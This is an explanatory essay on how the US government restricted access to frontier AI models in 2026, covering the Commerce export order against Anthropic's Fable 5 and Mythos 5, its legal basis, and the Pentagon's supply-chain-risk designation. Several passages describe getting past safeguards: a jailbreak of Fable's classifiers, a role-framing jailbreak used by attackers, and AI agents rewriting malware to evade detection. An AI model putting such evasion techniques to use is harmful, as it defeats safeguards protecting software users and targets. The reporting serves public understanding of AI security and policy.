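# Who Decides Who Counts as a Bad Actor? State Restrictions on Access to Frontier AI

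## What is a "bad actor", and what can a state restrict in that name?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*), so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide.

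Both were frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments want to keep such models away from "bad actors", meaning people, companies or states that somebody expects to misuse a technology. A designation is an official's act of placing a named party, or a whole class such as "foreign nationals", in a threat category with legal consequences. Unlike a criminal conviction, which is based on something a person did, a designation is mostly based on a prediction of what someone will do, and that prediction can rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

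### Conduct, status and affiliation

The most familiar ground for calling someone a bad actor is their conduct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used the company's Claude models to break into the email of Ukrainian and other European officials. Anthropic shut the operation down because of what the group was doing, and few people would object to that.

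Status is a fact about a person or company that doesn't depend on what they do, such as nationality or country of incorporation. The June order was based on status, so it covered both a Canadian nurse and a Russian intelligence officer.

Affiliation concerns ties to others, such as who owns a company or which army runs a laboratory. In May 2026 an automated filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways relevant to how it spreads and evades immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, which was part of the reason Anthropic investigated further. People do not always know their own affiliations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a sham research centre in Latin America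 that Russian operatives appeared to control. According to OpenAI, the local staff seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for.

In practice, the grounds for restricting access overlap. Two other scientists in Anthropic's report used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins. Both presented the work as largely therapeutic, and the company could not tell from their requests whether they had a harmful purpose. It banned their accounts because they had connected from countries it does not serve. Anthropic writes of the scientists in all its biology cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm". A person can therefore lose access as a suspected threat without anyone alleging that they meant harm.

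Restricting access by affiliation can exclude innocent people, and Anthropic offers one rough measure of how many. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm.

### A model, a border, a person, a supplier

Having decided that somebody is a threat, a state still has to choose what to restrict.

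A state can restrict a model for everybody, without accusing any particular user of anything. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the US government asked it to begin with a small group of "trusted partners", organisations that get a restricted model before the public does. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an attack on the policy from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the episode.

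An official deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict can ask whether it gives an adversary anything that other available models do not. Hoefer calls this the incremental-risk approach and expects it to keep controls rare. Alternatively, the official can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, which would cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer still thinks there is a serious argument for this broader test, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

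A state can also use export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. These controls can apply inside the state's own territory too. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco can count as a "deemed export" to that engineer's country. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

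The last target is a supplier, from which the state wants to protect itself as a customer. In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). This procurement category covers firms whose products an enemy might use to sabotage or subvert government systems. Within about three months, Washington had treated the same company both as a danger to the state and as the holder of something too valuable for foreigners to use.

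### Where the weights are

Which of these restrictions can work depends on whether users have their own copy of a model or only remote access to it. A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch the traffic, change the safeguards or close an account.

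Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the evidence, stresses that such a release is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a file down, but they cannot delete the copies people have already made, and users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model. Once a model is published, a government has no one it can order to cut off a particular person's access. It can give that order to a company that keeps its weights private and offers only remote access, which is one reason American restrictions fall so heavily on such companies. A company whose weights were stolen would lose that control over access, though no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the report.

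Remote access is also hard to describe in the terms of export law, which developed around identifiable things that pass from one party to another. A model's weights do not move when someone uses it remotely. Hoefer asks what has left the country when a user in Paris types a question and a server in Virginia computes the answer: the weights, the computation, or the capability itself.

### From "malicious use" to "bad actors"

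Much of the present vocabulary goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 researchers that grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. One of them was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. The researchers expected AI to make attacks cheaper, which would allow more people to carry them out, increase their pace and make more targets worthwhile. They also raised the idea of "central access licensing", a forerunner of today's gated models.

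Brundage and colleagues "loosely" defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they acknowledged that readers might disagree about what counts. They did not exempt states, and under the heading of political security they discussed surveillance and repression, which governments carry out, sometimes against their own citizens.

The phrase is now used more broadly. Anthropic writes of safeguards that stop "bad actors" from misusing Claude, and elsewhere in the same document of "state actors of concern" and "unauthorized labs". An unauthorised lab may only want to build a better product. Much current practice depends on who users are and where they are, rather than on what they mean to do, which was the 2018 paper's focus. This is partly because misuse became real and proved hard to spot from the requests alone.

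### What people have done with the models

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. The Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report built AI agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. A lone French-speaking activist used stolen access keys to copy about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. In a case of plain fraud, a studio in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps over two weeks in April 2026, and at least 25,000 people talked to them believing they were human.

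Other companies report similar cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code read like a textbook and contained an invented severity score. They think their discovery may have stopped the attack. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and that 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

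In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was cautious about how much harm AI had added. It said that AI had mostly sped up or enlarged familiar kinds of attack, and that a rise in recorded attacks might partly reflect better detection. It had found no report of a fully autonomous attack in the real world. Anthropic's later cases suggest a larger role for AI. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic described in September, AI agents carried out or coordinated the work directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

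The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Anthropic warns that the examples in its report are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The report also bears directly on the June order because, apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse it describes involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The documented damage came from weaker models that stayed on sale. This is poor evidence that the stronger models are safe, since Fable reached the public only in June and had heavier safeguards, but it does mean that the case for restricting them rests more on predicted harm than on documented harm.

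### Why a request seldom gives its author away

The other grounds are needed because bad conduct is hard to recognise, and in computer security it is often impossible to recognise. Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in a program, and defenders often write the same exploit code as attackers to prove that a flaw matters before repairing it. Brundage and colleagues made this point in 2018, and it has become more pressing as models have got better at this work. A filter that refuses every request to find or exploit a flaw also blocks defenders, while attackers can switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

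In the dispute behind the June order, the government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable, but that someone probably would in time. Jailbreaks can be simple. Google's analysts watched attackers tell a model that it was a network security expert auditing a router.

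The same ambiguity exists in other fields. CyberScoop, reporting on OpenAI's threat research, describes investigators sorting through a "gray zone" of requests that could serve either purpose. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. In one of Anthropic's cases, a buyer for a Moscow design bureau sought European-made components through Chinese middlemen. Each request, for a price quote or a supplier's name, looked mundane. Anthropic adds that more skilled attackers have better cover stories.

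The company concludes from this that content filters cannot be enough for advanced biology, and that providers will need "account and institutional signals" to verify who is asking. The inference is reasonable, and it means that a private company has arrived on its own at judging users partly by status and affiliation. This harms honest researchers whose institution or address counts against them, because they can do nothing in the conversation itself to prove good faith.

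Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises a different difficulty. Developers do it routinely with their own models, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a rival does it covertly and on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI identified over 15,000 accounts in a campaign against its own models, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). The conduct is fairly easy to identify, but what kind of wrong it is remains disputed. Anthropic says that the copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards, which would make it a security matter. It is also a commercial injury to Anthropic, which both investigates the conduct and closes the accounts. A government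 that bases a designation on such findings is therefore relying on evidence from a company with a conflict of interest.

### Lawful, legitimate, accountable

Critics and defenders of these restrictions are often asking different questions. A restriction is legal if the law gives the official the power to impose it and the official stays within that power. It is legitimate if the official has the right to make the decision and the people affected have a reason to comply beyond fear of the penalty. Officials are accountable if somebody else can demand their reasons, examine the evidence and reverse a mistake.

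Someone can object to how a state restricts a model without denying that the restriction is legal or legitimate. Anthropic obeyed the June directive the same day and called it a legal directive, but complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair statutory process. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate", but still wants Congress to require disclosure and guarantee access to the courts whenever a president restricts a model.

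## How did a rule about foreigners switch off two AI models for everyone?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public because, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

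A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that let developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a new frontier model before its release. Officials made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that Anthropic and the government had tested Fable together before the launch and that the government had approved it.

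### Friday 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June officials began calling Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Anthropic kept Fable running. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

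Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted the wording, which Bloomberg had obtained. In US export law, a foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. Under the letter's terms, an American in Ohio could keep using Fable, and so could a Canadian with a green card.

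The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any failure to comply, and the company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for everyone. With a few weeks' notice, it might have built an identity check and kept serving its American customers.

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI publication Transformer, argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for Americans too, and used export law knowing that Anthropic would have to close access altogether. There is good evidence for the first claim. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government's national security apparatus was better protected. The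 90-minute request also made no distinction between American and foreign users, if the company's side describes it correctly. The second claim is a guess about motive. Officials may have used export law simply because it was the one power Commerce could use on a Friday afternoon.

### The powers in the letter

The order is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which determine who needs a licence to send what to whom. BIS normally puts controlled items on a public list that any exporter can check. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added model weights to that list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. No entry on the list covered Fable when it came out.

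BIS can bypass the list by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company is told, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would usually need. The State, Defense and Energy departments have to sign off when they review licence applications, but they don't have to sign off on these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this order had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

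BIS fairly commonly sends such letters to American makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, and a public restriction on the same customers often follows. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the text of the June letter was public, found nothing new in the tool itself but called the breadth of this use unprecedented. Lutnick's letter covered nearly everyone who is not American, while the usual letter concerns a known buyer.

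Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) (15 C.F.R. 744.22), which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" or serve a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the fear has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do in a cyberattack. But a provision about military intelligence in certain countries was used to support a ban that covered even a hospital in Norway. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use. One could argue that only a worldwide rule stops a Russian officer from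 opening an account through Norway, though controls on goods face the same problem, since goods can also travel through third countries.

The other ground was a provision of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The next paragraph, 4817(b)(2), sets out a process of interagency review and public notice for identifying such technologies. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority he had to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Commerce could perhaps argue that the word "interim" lets it act first and consult afterwards, but if it never went through the longer process,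 that process would be optional.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the four kinds of transaction the letter covered: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last is called a "deemed export" and counts as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence.

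### Is access an export?

All of this assumes that Anthropic was exporting or releasing something when a foreigner used Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis from three days after the order, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the outputs and the use of the running model.

Weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself, and giving them to a foreign person is probably a release. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect almost nobody except the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

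Outputs do reach the customer. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the "development" or "use" of an item they control, and those items include some software and equipment for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote instructions for building such software for a foreign user, the instructions might themselves be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received them. Of the government's possible arguments, this one fits the wording of the regulations best.

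It fits the June letter badly, though. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay written after Bloomberg published the letter's text, notes that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs. He also did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone develop. Most of what people ask Fable for has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. To justify banning all use because some answers are dangerous, the government has to argue that the company cannot prevent those answers. The legal argument therefore depends on how good Fable's safeguards were, which was the fact in dispute.

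That leaves access, where a customer abroad types a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS has considered comparable situations for years. In 2014 it advised that a company does not export software when customers use it in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat each customer interaction as a potential export. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The advisory opinions have limits, because BIS wrote them about specific facts, well before anyone could rent a model with Fable's abilities, and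 an agency can change its position. But they were still on its website in June, and Mayer Brown reads Lutnick's letter as assuming a power over remote access that BIS had consistently disclaimed.

Commerce would probably reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can use distillation to copy part of the model's ability. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to object code, the form machines run, which is converted from the source code programmers write. A determined engineer can slowly and imperfectly work back from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat one.

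The analogy is good but perhaps a little generous to Anthropic, which has itself reported distillation involving many millions of exchanges, enough to make the loss more than theoretical. The argument from distillation still supports a control on bulk extraction through thousands of accounts much more strongly than a rule that stops one accountant in Toronto from asking one question.

Other statutes would not have saved the order. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already cover some cloud-based services, so in that respect the act reaches further than export law. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. Export law has its own exception for widely disseminated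 software, which Anthropic could plausibly rely on, according to the Harvard essay. But it is unclear whether a model counts as disseminated when hundreds of millions of people can use it and nobody can download it.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible before he had seen the letter. The Harvard essay, written after its text was available, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", and a customer argues the same in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. The essay's view seems more accurate, because Commerce's case was strongest for the few foreign employees who handle weights, while almost everyone affected was an ordinary customer, for whom its case was weakest.

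### A gap that Congress had noticed

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could regulate, in addition to exports, re-exports and transfers, a foreign person's use of a controlled item "through a network connection", if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to enact the bill.

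Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act said the government did not yet have the power to control remote access. Mike Lawler, the sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models remotely on American chips.

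This weakens Commerce's case but doesn't settle the matter. Legislators' beliefs in 2026 are weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, and Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that already exists. Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said only that existing law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. The sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, and hardly at all of people who use a finished chatbot.

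Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told the House during the debate that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text that the House passed has no such list and refers only to "a foreign person", the same term that Lutnick used five months later to cover everyone. If the bill had been law in June, it would have gone a long way towards fixing the order's legal weakness, but it would have left the order's breadth to the Secretary's judgement. It would at least have required Commerce to keep congressional committees informed of any planned regulations, the risk behind them and their likely economic effect.

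BIS has since issued a public rule on one kind of remote access. The new controls, issued on 16 November 2026, apply to certain foreign data centres that sell remote use of their computing power (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) presents the rule as a restriction on China. The rule covers computing power, so it does not settle whether a company like Anthropic is exporting when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

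### How bad was the jailbreak?

The government never published its evidence. The fullest statement of its case came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He posted it on X the day after the order and described it as "what I believe to be true" after conversations with people inside and outside government, so even this account is partly second-hand.

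The case for the restriction is serious. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was dangerous and kept it from the public. Fable was Mythos with guardrails. A trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way through the guardrails, so anyone who learned the method could use Mythos for the price of a subscription. According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. He says the administration acted only then, "reluctantly", and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports the charge that Anthropic, after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, was now putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

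Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

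What Anthropic means by "narrow" depends on how Fable's safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get the model to do something the classifiers should have blocked without producing anything harmful, if the request fell within that margin. Anthropic says this was the case with Amazon's finding.

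Over the following two weeks, Anthropic tested this claim by giving other models the same tasks. Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had also written code to show how a flaw could be exploited, which Anthropic did not mention in its statement of 12 June. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that too.

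If the tests are right, an adversary gained nothing from Amazon's examples that a Chinese model would not already have provided. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only those examples. The public has only the company's assurance that the same method exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Fox Business reports the opposite, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Neither Amazon nor the government has released anything that would let an outsider tell which account is right.

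Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's findings and worked for neither side, so her judgement counts for more than most here. She wrote that Amazon's prompts were of a kind meant to support defensive work and involved no mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Her account makes Anthropic's position on the severity of the findings the stronger one.

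The accounts of whether the company refused to cooperate may be closer than they sound. An official complained to Fox Business of "recklessness" and said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat, said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and insisted that nobody had refused to fix anything. Amodei argued on the calls that the flaw was narrow, according to Politico's reporting in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and Fable stayed online. An official who thought he was dealing with a cyberweapon could take that as a refusal, while a company asked to withdraw its main new product within an hour and a half, without details, could see it as a request for evidence.

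The order also came while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for labeling it a "supply-chain risk." Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the ability itself was intolerable, though it does not prove a vendetta.

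### The report of a China-linked group

A second explanation for the order rests on one anonymous source. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) of the news site Semafor cited a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report could not establish how the White House had learned of this, which group it was or how it had gained access. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it prohibits the use of its products in China.

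The claim would explain why the order covered Mythos as well as Fable, the model Amazon had jailbroken. The jailbreak doesn't explain why a small group of vetted partners lost Mythos, since their version already had fewer safeguards and they didn't need a jailbreak. A leak from that group would be a reason to cut off its access, and would fit Lutnick's choice of a provision about military intelligence. One leak had already happened in April, when outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model of the time. But this doesn't prove the claim. As Reuters describes it, Lutnick's letter concerned what foreign military intelligence might do with the models, and Reuters reports no allegation in it that anyone had done so.

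### The defenders' objection

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and the Associated Press more than 100. The signatories made two main arguments, according to the AP's account in ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). First, they said the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them regularly use other models for the same work. Second, they argued that with Chinese models only months behind the best American ones, taking the best defensive tools away from defenders without a good reason is dangerous.

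The signatories' two arguments, that Mythos is nothing special and that defenders lose a great deal without it, conflict somewhat. If defenders do lose a great deal, Mythos can probably do things that other models cannot, as Anthropic maintains, and attackers would want those abilities too. The signatories' practical argument is stronger. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair as many as possible, so even a modest improvement in the tools greatly helps people who check software all day. The signatories also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future, a request that remains valid whatever the facts about Fable turn out to be.

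### How the models came back

The company and officials talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, citing "significant progress" and finding that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give that model to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable, the version with the heavier safeguards, stayed off. Officials had replaced a rule about nationality with a list of approved organisations, so foreigners at listed firms could now use a model that was still unavailable to Americans at unlisted ones.

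Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older model. It also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, the department's own experts thought highly of the protections whose weakness was supposedly the reason for the order.

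On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable became available again worldwide. Mythos remained available only to its approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

Besides making the repair, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, a "significant" share of computing power for joint research, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because companies and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. A jailbreak scores higher on the proposed scale if it adds more to what existing tools can do, helps with more kinds of attack, takes less skill to use, and is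 easier to find. Amazon's discovery would have scored close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are sound.

Commerce said it lifted the controls because of these promises. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), its letter of 30 June refers to Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic falls short or circumstances change. Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although no American statute requires developers to get approval for a frontier model before selling it to Americans.

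## Can a domestic company be the threat if it means no harm?

Three months before Commerce restricted what Anthropic could offer foreigners, the Pentagon decided that the company was a danger to the United States. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Officials did not allege that it worked for a foreign power. Two courts have since had to decide whether laws about sabotage can apply to a supplier that openly says what it won't do.

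### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public version, and could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. Throughout, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a person deciding. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the first of the two cases.

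In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department asked for the right to "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law was not written with AI's ability to use information about Americans in mind. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

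Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's ruling, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

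Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X, added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and wrote, "This decision is final." Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael was the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, and his memorandum justified the designation.

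By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, the government treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before Hegseth declared the company a threat to it. Lin counted this against the government. The two positions are compatible if the danger is only that a supplier might refuse, since a refusal does more harm when the military depends on the product. They make little sense together if the danger is sabotage, because the government would have little reason to force a suspected saboteur to supply software to the armed forces.

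### Two statutes with different verbs

Hegseth made the designation under two statutes at once. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of concern in Congress around 2010 that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks on its systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lin's ruling quotes the first definition, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court's decision in the second case, quotes the other. (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.)

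| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system's function | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product's function |
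| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal agencies' information technology |
| Advance notice to the supplier | No | Yes, unless the agency head finds an urgent national security interest |
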